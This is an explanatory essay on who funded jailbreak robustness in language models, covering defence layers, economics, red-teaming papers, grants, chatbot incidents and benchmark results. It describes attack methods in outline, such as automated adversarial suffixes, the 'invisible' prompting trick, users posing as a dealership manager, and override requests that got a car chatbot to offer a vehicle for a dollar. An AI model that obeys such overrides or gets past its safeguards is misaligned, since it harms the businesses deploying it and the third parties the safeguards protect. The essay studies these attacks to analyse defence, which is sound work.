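# Who paid for jailbreak robustness: customers, safety teams or governments

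## What is jailbreak robustness, and how could one tell who paid for it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests and add other safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that a user designs to get help those safeguards should block. Jailbreak robustness is how hard, slow or expensive it is to find a jailbreak that works.

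AI companies have used staff time and computing power to make jailbreaks harder to find, and have frustrated some customers in the process. The groups with reasons to want this work include business customers who build products on the models, executives who fear a scandal, employees who worry about catastrophe, and governments. Asking who paid can mean asking whose money the companies spent, or whose wishes led them to spend it on robustness instead of on faster models or lower prices. Nearly all the money comes from customers and investors, whatever a company does with it. The second question is harder, and answering it requires estimating what the company would have spent on robustness without those wishes.

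### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose vocabulary for attacks on AI systems is widely used, treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the person using the model (NIST, 2025). It calls an attack universal if it works on a range of separate queries, but leaves each study to decide how wide that range must be. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence meant to stop AI models from helping with weapons. In the first trial, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list. The list for a public demonstration had eight questions.

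The threshold also matters outside the laboratory. In June 2026 the US government, apparently because of a jailbreak, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic described the evidence as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). A model can resist every universal jailbreak tried on it and still be vulnerable to a narrow one.

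Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, usually with a different victim. A third party hides hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model then acts against its own user, for instance by leaking private data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likens such a model to an "inherently confusable deputy", because an outsider can get it to use someone else's authority for the outsider's benefit. NIST observes that in many cases the victim is the model's primary user.

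Some sources don't separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a post on NIST's guide, objects that the agency wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a scientific assessment with advisers from 30 countries, uses "prompt injection" for inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, which includes much of what other writers call jailbreaking. Its November 2025 update, drawing on developers' own reports, says such attacks succeed about half the time when the attacker has ten tries. A company that lowers that rate may have protected its customers, strangers or both, so anyone tracing money should be careful with the figure.

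### The layers of defence

Developers start with refusal training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer, including refusals where a refusal is right. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. Bengio and colleagues report that these methods improved steadily during 2025, but that attackers routinely found new ways to get past them.

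Input and output classifiers are smaller models that screen requests to the main model and its answers, and block those that look harmful. They add protection only to the extent that they block attacks the main model lets through, and NIST warns that the two may tend to fail on the same attacks. Suppose the model and the classifier each let through one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they fail on the same attacks, one in ten still gets past both, the same as with no classifier.

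Account monitoring works more slowly. The company logs what users do, looks for people who keep probing, and can ban them or ask for proof of identity. Developers find weaknesses in the other layers through red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Neither blocks attacks by itself. NIST cautions that such tests can miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find, and that they measure robustness only at the time of the test. A claim about robustness therefore means little without some idea of how hard the testers tried.

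*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that attacks designed to draw out harmful answers have become more difficult, but users can still sometimes get such answers. All of this concerns models that a company runs on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, anyone can download the model, remove much of its training to refuse, and run it without any classifier or monitor.

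### A refund and a weapon

Suppose a bank buys access to a model and puts a chatbot on its website, and customers discover that they can talk the chatbot into promising refunds the bank does not owe. To use invented figures, if this happens 500 times a year and costs the bank £200 each time, in money or in the trouble of breaking the promise, the bank loses £100,000 a year. A more robust model that prevented four-fifths of these cases would be worth up to £80,000 a year to the bank, and the developer could charge for some of that. The bank has a reason to pay because it suffers the harm itself and is also the developer's customer.

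Buyers do react to problems like these. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD turned off its AI customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear on command, according to a passage from *The Economist* quoted in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025). DPD was embarrassed and also lost the use of its chatbot.

Now suppose that a user gets the same bank's chatbot to help with a weapon. If the chance of this leading to an attack is one in ten million per year, and an attack would do £100 billion of damage, the expected harm is £10,000 a year, almost all of it to people who have never dealt with the bank. If 10,000 businesses run similar chatbots, the total is £100 million a year, but no single buyer has much reason to pay to prevent its share. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the sale, so that neither buyer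 nor seller has to count it.

Commercial demand for the second kind of defence may even be negative. When a classifier blocks a microbiologist's legitimate question (a false positive), she would prefer a product without the classifier, other things being equal. So would a would-be attacker, who may also be a paying subscriber. A successful jailbreak also tends to embarrass the model's developer rather than the firms that build with its models. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, remarks that application developers don't see it as their problem "if an LLM embarrasses its vendor" with a dangerous recipe.

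The law can move some of the cost back onto the companies. An article in Lawfare argues that the prospect of damages and settlements gives AI developers a reason to reduce serious harm to third parties as well as to consumers. But a firm can't pay out more than it owns, so liability that exceeds its assets deters it no more than liability that would just bankrupt it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this problem, along with racing between companies and slow regulation, among the reasons frontier developers underinvest in safety. The externality argument predicts less spending on strangers' safety than would be best for everyone. That still allows for some spending, and the argument doesn't establish who provides it.

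The two kinds of harm also sometimes overlap, so it is useful to ask who bears most of the loss. If the bank's chatbot helped someone make a weapon and newspapers found out, the bank would suffer too. An injected instruction can also make a company's software harm outsiders.

That loss depends on what a jailbroken model can still do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost only 7.7%. The study covers one model family, and in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model did on its own, performance fell by 40%. Still, developers can no longer assume that a jailbroken model will give poor help.

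### Forms of payment and possible payers

Only a small part of the spending is public. For example, Anthropic advertised a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its first trial of the classifiers. Staff costs are harder to measure, since the same engineer may work on refusals one month and on something unrelated the next. Classifiers use computing power on every request they screen, which raises the cost of inference (the computing that answers users) for as long as the defence runs. When a customer is blocked, she loses an answer, and the company loses money only if she leaves. A delayed launch may cost more than everything else together, but outsiders seldom learn that there was a delay, let alone why.

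Customers can pay for robustness by choosing the more robust product or accepting a higher price for it. A company can also spend on robustness to protect its reputation, even if no customer has asked for it. Employees concerned about severe harm work through policy. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had one by late 2025. Without such a policy, a researcher who wants a classifier has to win an argument against people with sales targets. Once the policy exists, the classifier may be required before the model can launch, so anyone who wants to skip it has to argue for doing so.

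Governments can legislate, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI risk management as still largely voluntary. They also contribute staff time, as when employees of Britain's AI Safety Institute attacked prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers. Two private firms did the same, and Anthropic thanks all three. Philanthropists can fund research and testing outside the companies, which may change what the companies do without appearing in their budgets.

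Spending also shifts between companies in the supply chain. Fast Company Middle East gives the example of a medical software company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model. Both companies invest in safety, and requirements placed on one can change how much the other contributes. A bank that worries about refunds might buy a filter from a specialist and ask nothing of the model's developer, in which case the developer's budget would not reflect the bank's demand for robustness.

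### Five tests

One way to tell who paid for jailbreak robustness is to look at what happened just before the spending. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models after their own pre-release tests could not rule out that the models might help people create biological weapons. A customer such as a bank had no obvious reason to raise that question, so the sequence is some evidence that customers did not prompt the spending. It is weak evidence, though, because companies also act on what they expect, and a defence built ahead of a new law will look spontaneous. Some triggers may also be missing from the public record. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) argues that markets punish a company for disclosing misuse of its product while silent competitors escape. If so, some of the incidents that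 prompted spending will never be made public.

A second test is to look at whom the defence is meant to protect. A classifier that detects questions about nerve agents does little for a bank, while a defence against injected instructions does a great deal for a business that lets a model read its email. The test works well for specific defences like these, but badly for general ones such as refusal training and account monitoring. Those protect customers and the public at once, and no one outside the company can work out how much of the spending was for each. Knowing whom a defence protects also doesn't establish the motive, since a firm may protect the public to avoid bad press.

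If customers drove the spending, companies that sell to the same customers should have similar defences. Large gaps between them would suggest a cause inside the companies, such as a policy or a founder's convictions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that robustness to widely accessible jailbreaks varies substantially across providers. But it doesn't measure how much each provider spent. A company with weaker defences may have spent as much as its competitors but less skilfully, or it may sell a less capable model and see less need for protection. Similar results would be ambiguous too, because competitors can also converge by obeying the same regulator or copying one another's published research.

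Insiders' statements are also evidence, but they have to be weighed against what the speakers stand to gain. Anthropic writes that it wants better jailbreak defences so that it can safely deploy more capable models under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is direct testimony about motive, which only insiders can give, but it comes from a company that benefits from a reputation for care. Safety researchers have an interest in crediting their own field, and sales staff in crediting customer demand. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of vendors who claim that their prompt injection filters catch 95% of attacks, and the same suspicion should extend to what such vendors say about demand. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, though even a candid insider usually saw only one part of the decision.

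The most demanding test is whether a company keeps a defence that costs it sales. Bengio and colleagues note that limiting what a model can do may hinder commercial objectives, and give coding as an example, since the skill that customers prize can also help an attacker. A company that keeps a safeguard in such a case shows that something outweighs the lost revenue, at least for the moment. The evidence is rarely that clear. Anthropic said its own prototype, which refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power, "might not be practical to deploy", and then developed a cheaper version. Commerce may have set the limit, or the engineers may simply have been fixing a clumsy tool before using it. A safeguard may also survive because the law requires it or because executives expect it to pay in the long run, and outsiders can't observe the sales that a company would have made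 without it.

Two difficulties affect all five tests. First, motives are mixed, often in one person. An executive who approves a classifier may fear both an attack and the headline about it, and could not say afterwards which fear decided the matter. Second, safety staff may create the demand that they later meet. For example, researchers at a developer might publish a study of how easily models help with weapons. Journalists report it, a bank's compliance department adds a question about jailbreaks to its purchasing form, and a year later the developer's sales team asks for a better defence so that it can tick the box. The dates and testimony would indicate that a customer paid, but without the researchers the question might never have reached the form. The same can happen with governments when a rule copies a safeguard that a company's staff had already written into policy.

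No single test is therefore enough to establish who was responsible for a defence, and a customer's request or a government's rule has to be traced back to where the idea came from. Some combinations of results are much stronger evidence than others. For example, commercial demand is unlikely to be the cause if a defence protects people who aren't customers, a rival with the same customers lacks it, and the company kept it after it drove some buyers away.

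## Who paid for the first defences, from 2022 to 2024?

In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, four research groups published work on finding or blocking harmful answers from language models. Three worked at AI companies, and the fourth at a research organisation that did not sell a chatbot. They cited reasons ranging from brand damage to catastrophe, and one group cited both.

### Four papers before ChatGPT

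The earliest came in February from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke the chatbot, the rate rose above 40%, largely because 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The method finds weaknesses, but the paper leaves most of the repairs to later work.

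Perez and colleagues wrote on DeepMind's website that they wanted such a method because even a small risk of very harmful text made language models hard to use in products. They cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours in 2016 after users prompted it to post racist tweets. They also hoped the method would later help detect harms from advanced systems, including inner misalignment, in which a model learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. Most of these reasons fit a commercial motive, but inner misalignment was mainly a concern for safety researchers. The funding was also mixed. DeepMind employed most of the authors, while Perez, who was also at New York University, had fellowships from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and Open Philanthropy, a funder that counts risks from advanced AI among its priorities.

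Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to prevent failures so severe that even one would be too many. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested a way to do this on a harmless substitute task. A model continued short stories, and a classifier was trained to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team retrained it on what they found. After three rounds, the time contractors needed to find a new failure had roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with software that suggested which words to change, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

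On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 injuries out of 2,447 both before and after the retraining. A customer who used it only for such stories would have seen no benefit, which makes this kind of robustness hard to sell. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That did little damage here because the story generator could generate another, but a customer would be less willing to accept a blocked question.

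Anthropic ran a much larger study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get bad behaviour out of models of three sizes and four types. Only the type trained on people's ratings of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, was harder to attack at larger sizes. Models that drafted 16 answers and kept the least harmful were the hardest to attack at any size, though the researchers thought these models often stayed harmless by being evasive.

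The paper's stated reason is that the range of possible harms will probably grow as AI systems improve. But the workers' most common attacks concerned discrimination, hate speech and violence, and the researchers admitted they could not properly judge answers about bombs or drugs without experts. Anthropic paid most of the workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, wages for the whole collection would have been roughly $58,000 to $74,000, with staff and computing time on top. Anthropic then published the attacks for anyone to use, although Ganguli and colleagues noted that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such findings private, since they can be embarrassing.

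The commercial motive was clearest in OpenAI's paper that August. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They wrote that model providers want assurance that their models will not break the providers' own policies, and that customers sometimes need control over content to "reduce brand risk". Developers could use the classifier through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service their software could call to check text. OpenAI offered it alongside the models it sold, so it was more a bundled extra than a separate product. The company kept developing it, and by 2024, when *Advancing Content Moderation* tested such tools, it also screened images.

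Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI had built a moderation endpoint to screen inputs and outputs, partly, it said, because customers wanted one. The endpoint would have been useful to a bank worried about its chatbot using offensive language, but it had no category for weapons or for attempts to get around safeguards.

### An automated attack

Until 2023, people mostly devised jailbreaks themselves. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a program to search for strings of text, often meaningless to a reader, that would make a model comply when a user added them to a forbidden request. The method worked for 99 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna, a model with public weights. The team then tried strings found on public models against commercial ones. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for OpenAI's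 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the detailed results show 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and about 50% for GPT-4. The strings rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2.

The researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk), Google DeepMind and the engineering company Bosch. The Center for AI Safety supplied computing power. The money acknowledged in the paper came from the US government: the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation. Judging by their numbers, the military awards date from 2015 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The armed forces were probably funding research on the security of machine learning in general, which the researchers later applied to chatbots.

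Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. They also noticed that Claude's public chat site seemed to run a content filter that Anthropic's developer interface lacked. If they were right, Anthropic in mid-2023 was filtering the public version and leaving business customers to add their own filters. Fear of embarrassment fits that pattern better than pressure from business customers as an explanation, though a company might also reasonably leave filtering to developers who know their own users.

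### Free filters and obedient models

Meta released its Llama 2 models for anyone to download, and its guide for developers recommended guardrails on a product's inputs and outputs. In December 2023 it released a model for this purpose, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described in *Llama Guard*. It is a version of the smallest Llama 2 model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. They chose the smallest partly to keep down the cost of running it. Developers paid nothing for the model itself and could rewrite its categories of unsafe content to suit their own product. Meta may have benefited too, since a free filter makes Llama 2 easier to build into a product.

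The paper describes its categories as covering legal and policy risks relevant to developers. One category includes biological and chemical weapons as well as guns and explosives, but it contains only 166 of the 13,997 labelled requests, or just over 1%. The filter could have caught some requests for help with weapons, but Meta did not build it mainly for that.

Microsoft charged customers for its protection. In 2024 it added Prompt Shields to the content-safety service it sells on its Azure cloud. Prompt Shields screens for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents.

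OpenAI tried to change the model itself. A chatbot in a product receives instructions from the developer, requests from the user, and text from web pages or other tools. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models too often gave all three the same authority. For example, a customer could tell a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in third-party text. They did this mainly by showing it examples of conflicting instructions, each paired with the answer it would have given without the lower-ranking instruction.

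The largest gain, 63%, was in resistance to users who try to make a model reveal the developer's instructions, which the paper says could be considered intellectual property. Developers have an obvious reason to want that protection, and they get it as part of the model, without buying a separate filter. Resistance to jailbreaks also rose by more than 30%, although the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, so a defence designed for paying customers gave some protection to everyone else.

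Wallace and colleagues measured the spillover on collections of known jailbreaks, and expected that powerful attacks would probably still succeed. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. The hierarchy did not solve prompt injection, the problem it was meant for. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes prompt injection as documented in nearly every setting where companies use language models.

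The hierarchy paper also shows why a team's name is poor evidence of its motive. The paper thanks OpenAI's safety systems team, yet its main examples are stolen emails, leaked business instructions and sales bots that don't follow their instructions. A "safety" team can work to protect customers as well as the public.

### Grants for robustness research

Outside the companies, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was paying universities to study adversarial robustness, the ability of a machine-learning system to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. It described the research as "a means to improve AI safety" in most of these grants, and placed all of them under potential risks from advanced AI. It was funding this work by August 2021, the date of a grant listed in *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* on Longterm Wiki, a site that republishes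 grant records.

The first eight grants below total about $3.5 million. That is a minimum, because Open Philanthropy also mentions earlier support for Aditi Raghunathan without giving the amount.

| University | Lead researcher | Subject | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Madry | Adversarial robustness | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | Inputs that cause mistakes | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
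| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | Adversarial robustness | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | Adversarial robustness | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | Adversarial robustness | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Southern California | Robin Jia | Adversarial robustness and unfamiliar data | $320,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | Adversarial robustness | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
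| Purdue | Xiangyu Zhang | Robustness of language models | $170,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Virginia Smith and Steven Wu | Making models forget | $584,108 | Longterm Wiki |

Only the Purdue grant was explicitly for research on language models. Until then, research on adversarial robustness had mostly been about image recognition, so much of this money probably did more to train researchers than to protect chatbots.

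The funding continued after companies had begun building their own defences. According to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*, the last grant in the table dates from May 2025 and runs for two years, so it should still be paying for research in 2026. Unlearning removes knowledge from a model rather than blocking jailbreaks, but it could make a successful jailbreak less useful. The public agencies' funding is harder to compare, because the acknowledgements in Zou and colleagues' paper list the awards without amounts.

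### Who supplied the methods and the people?

Safety researchers sometimes claim that product teams later built on their work, and the papers document at least one case. To train Llama Guard, its free filter for harmful content, Meta took only the opening messages from the attacks that Anthropic had collected and published. It had one of its own models write new replies and asked its in-house red team to label the results. Some of the requests in the filter's training data therefore came from crowdworkers whom Anthropic had paid in 2022.

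Anthropic's decision to publish its data probably saved Meta some time and money, but Llama Guard is unlikely to have depended on it. Meta could have paid for similar attacks itself, since the wages came to well under $100,000, and a smaller public collection of about 5,000 hostile conversations already existed. Meta also did the labelling, which needed more expertise than writing the attacks.

The link between DeepMind's red-teaming paper and OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is similar. Wallace and colleagues produced prompt injections for training by rewarding an attacking model whenever it confused its target, and they cite the DeepMind paper, by Perez and colleagues, for this kind of automated red-teaming. Alongside it, they cite a 2019 paper on automated attacks. Eric Wallace was the first author of both that paper and the hierarchy paper, and had been working on the problem for years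 before DeepMind published its version.

Training with human feedback is the strongest reason to credit safety researchers with the first defences. Zou and colleagues call it the prevailing way to make models behave, and cite as one of its sources a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others. Christiano and Leike were both safety researchers, and two of their co-authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped write Anthropic's red-teaming paper. But the method also makes models more helpful, so a company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to develop it, perhaps somewhat later.

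Researchers moved between organisations, as methods did. Perez co-wrote Anthropic's red-teaming study within months of his DeepMind paper. Catherine Olsson also co-wrote the Anthropic study, and someone of the same name, presumably the same person, is listed as an investigator on several of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants. Kolter, whose research Open Philanthropy funded, co-wrote the 2023 attack paper. According to Alexander Robey's website, he is a postdoctoral researcher advised by Kolter and is also affiliated with Gray Swan, a start-up that aims to build attack-resistant models. Wagner co-wrote a defence against prompt injection that OpenAI's hierarchy paper discusses as related work. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's grant to Berkeley paid for that defence.

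Safety researchers, in turn, adapted earlier work on the ordinary problem of rude chatbots. Ziegler and colleagues say that their use of human attackers most resembles an earlier project to strengthen a classifier for offensive speech. Perez and colleagues trained a classifier on the small collection of hostile conversations that Meta could have used.

### Would ChatGPT have forced the work anyway?

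Once ChatGPT was public, anyone could try to make it misbehave and post the result. A company with a popular chatbot would have needed some defence even if nobody on its staff had thought about catastrophe. OpenAI had already built its moderation system by then, and Tay had shown years earlier what could happen without adequate protection. The arguments for Llama Guard and the instruction hierarchy don't depend on extreme risks either. It seems very likely that companies would have had refusal training, content filters and some protection for developers' instructions by 2024 anyway.

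It is less clear that those defences would have been built to withstand a determined attacker. Markov and colleagues judged their classifier by how accurately it labelled text, as Inan and colleagues did with Llama Guard, while OpenAI tested its instruction hierarchy on fixed sets of attacks. Redwood instead measured how long a person who kept trying would need to get past its classifier. That measure is much more relevant to someone who wants help with a weapon and can spend days trying to get it, which is the kind of attacker Anthropic had in mind for its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025.

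The history of image recognition gives some reason to doubt that the market alone would have produced defences against jailbreaks. Researchers had spent about a decade on defences against inputs designed to fool image recognition systems. Yet Zou and colleagues report that hardly anyone used the best of them, because they needed too much computing power, made the systems less accurate and usually stopped only a narrow range of attacks. The same could easily have happened with chatbots. The comparison isn't perfect, since far more people have a reason to jailbreak a chatbot than to fool an image classifier, and a successful jailbreak is easier to publicise.

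ChatGPT is also hard to treat as an alternative explanation to safety research, because OpenAI had trained it with human feedback. Without safety researchers, ChatGPT might not have existed in November 2022, or might have been cruder and harder to turn into a product. Both the defences and the pressure on companies to build them could then have come later.

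## What protection do business customers pay for?

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can be harmed if the chatbot leaks a customer's records, follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email, or insults users. The company can buy the early filters from Microsoft and OpenAI, but specialist firms now also sell filters that work with any developer's model. It can also buy software that attacks its application so that its engineers can find weaknesses before the public does.

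Businesses pay for this kind of protection, but it is less clear how much of it would hinder someone who wanted help with a weapon.

### How a filter works

Suppose a bank's chatbot can look up customers' accounts. When a customer types a question, the bank's software first passes it to a filter that looks for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions and for subjects the bank does not want to discuss. If the question passes, the software fetches the customer's account details and perhaps some pages from the bank's help documents, and a filter checks these for hidden instructions. The model then receives the bank's instructions, the question and the fetched material, and writes an answer. Another filter checks the answer for problems such as other people's account numbers, bad language and promises the bank has not approved. If it finds any, the customer gets a stock reply instead.

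Some of the best protection comes from restricting the software around the model, rather than from the model or its filters. If the bank's software only fetches the account of the logged-in customer, no jailbreak can make the chatbot reveal anyone else's balance. A chatbot without access to the payments system cannot send a refund, even if it promises one. A bank that spends heavily on these restrictions gets a safer product, but the model is as easy to jailbreak as before.

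A business with a narrow purpose can also be much stricter than the developer of a general model. A car dealer can block every question that isn't about cars, and few buyers will mind. Anthropic and OpenAI can't block every question about viruses, because some of their customers are virologists.

### A one-dollar car and a rude poem

In late 2023 a programmer named White visited the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, he noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT and asked it to write code, which it did. After his screenshots spread, other people tried the chatbot too. The Decoder reported that some pretended to be the dealership's manager. One user got the chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. The dollar car in OpenAI's paper on the instruction hierarchy closely resembles this case.

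The car normally cost over $76,000, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but the dealer did not honour the offer and shut the chatbot down. Journalists at The Autopian could not confirm the screenshots at first hand. When they tried the chatbot about a day after the flaw became public, Fullpath, which supplied it, had apparently locked it down.

A few weeks later, DPD had trouble with a chatbot that swore. Fortune (2024) identified the customer responsible as Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, who asked the chatbot for a joke after it failed to connect him to a person. The chatbot later called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. BusinessLIVE's *There once was a chatbot named DPD that could joke and swear* (2024) reports that DPD blamed an error after a system update and said it had used AI successfully in its online chat for years.

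Both companies were embarrassed and lost the use of a chatbot for a time. Neither chatbot helped anyone do anything dangerous, and a model's own jailbreak defences would probably not have prevented either incident. ChatGPT is supposed to write computer code and rude poems on request. The mistake was letting it do so on a car dealer's website, and Fullpath could correct that without OpenAI making the model more robust.

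### Takeovers and surveys

Large companies have bought several of the specialist firms. Cisco agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI, Check Point to buy Lakera, and F5 to buy CalypsoAI. All four buyers already sold network equipment or security to businesses and presumably expected the same customers to want protection for AI. The firms they bought offered various combinations of filters and testing, and Protect AI also scanned model files for malicious code. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing applications built on language models.

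The deals are good evidence that businesses will pay to protect their own applications, but poor evidence about jailbreaks in particular. Most of the buyers did not announce a price. Even if they all had, nobody outside the firms could tell which protection customers wanted, because the products deal with data leaks, injected instructions and jailbreaks together.

Surveys of how businesses choose a model could help show what protection they pay for. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform* cites the firm's survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, in which productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%) were the leading measures of success with AI. Those figures show how businesses judge the results of using AI, not how they choose a model. Futurum, which sells research and advice to technology companies, also asserts that buyers are paying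 more attention to reliability and security, but "security" could mean anything from encryption to staff passwords.

Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise* advises businesses to watch how AI providers handle governance and safeguards under pressure. Forrester also sells advice, and a recommendation to buyers is weak evidence of what they already do. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* comes closer to reporting actual demand. It lists price, data retention and safeguards as subjects of customer feedback on an earlier model, Fable 5. The feedback on safeguards could include requests to relax them as well as to strengthen them.

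To find out whether jailbreak robustness sells models, a survey would have to list it as a separate answer alongside price, accuracy and data protection. Ideally, buyers would also say how much more they would pay for it, or how much accuracy or data protection they would give up to get it.

### Could buyers compare models?

A buyer who did care about jailbreaks would have had trouble comparing the leading models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tried to provide a standard test in 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, all with public weights. It left out models that companies offer only as a service, including Claude and the main models behind ChatGPT, because the companies' terms may prohibit jailbreak attempts and because MLCommons wanted to control who kept its test questions.

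The researchers gave the models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first plainly and then in the form of known jailbreaks. An answer usually counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave practical help with it. The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% with the plain requests to 18.7% with the jailbreaks, but the change varied widely by category.

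| Category | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% | 11.6 |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | 8.6 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 4.1 |
| Privacy | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.9 |

Jailbreaks made the least difference to some of the harms that a company with a chatbot has most reason to fear, namely hateful material and privacy breaches. The models often produced these when someone simply asked, so a company worried about them would gain more from better responses to ordinary requests than from better resistance to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks made the most difference for violence and weapons, where the victims are mostly outsiders.

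The samples are small, however. With 24 requests and eight models, each category has 192 answers to plain requests, so the 3.7% for weapons is seven answers. The requests are also not a random sample. In addition, a category that starts with a high rate has less room to rise.

Comparing individual models is harder still. The three smaller ones did about 21 percentage points worse on average under attack, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues do not know whether those three are robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave answers that the automated judge misclassified. On a sample that people had checked, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second rate can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least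 37.9% of all answers, and it flagged fewer. The checked answers were probably unusually difficult to judge, but a difference of a few points is still not a good reason to choose one model over another.

A buyer also could not use MLCommons's results to find the model that best resists requests about weapons. MLCommons published an overall grade for each model but held back the results by category because it could not yet give proper margins of error. FAR.AI's leaderboard compares commercial providers and concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks. Maple and colleagues point out that it omits hate, self-harm and non-violent crime, which ordinary chatbots are likely to encounter. A bank could therefore learn more about how commercial models handle weapons requests than about some problems that would cost it money.

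If buyers can't tell which model is more robust, a developer will struggle to charge more for robustness even when buyers want it. The lack of visible demand therefore doesn't necessarily mean that buyers don't want robustness.

### A dispute over data

The most detailed evidence about what large customers want comes from an argument about record-keeping. Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, meaning the provider discards each request and answer after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing this for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and began keeping conversations for 30 days.

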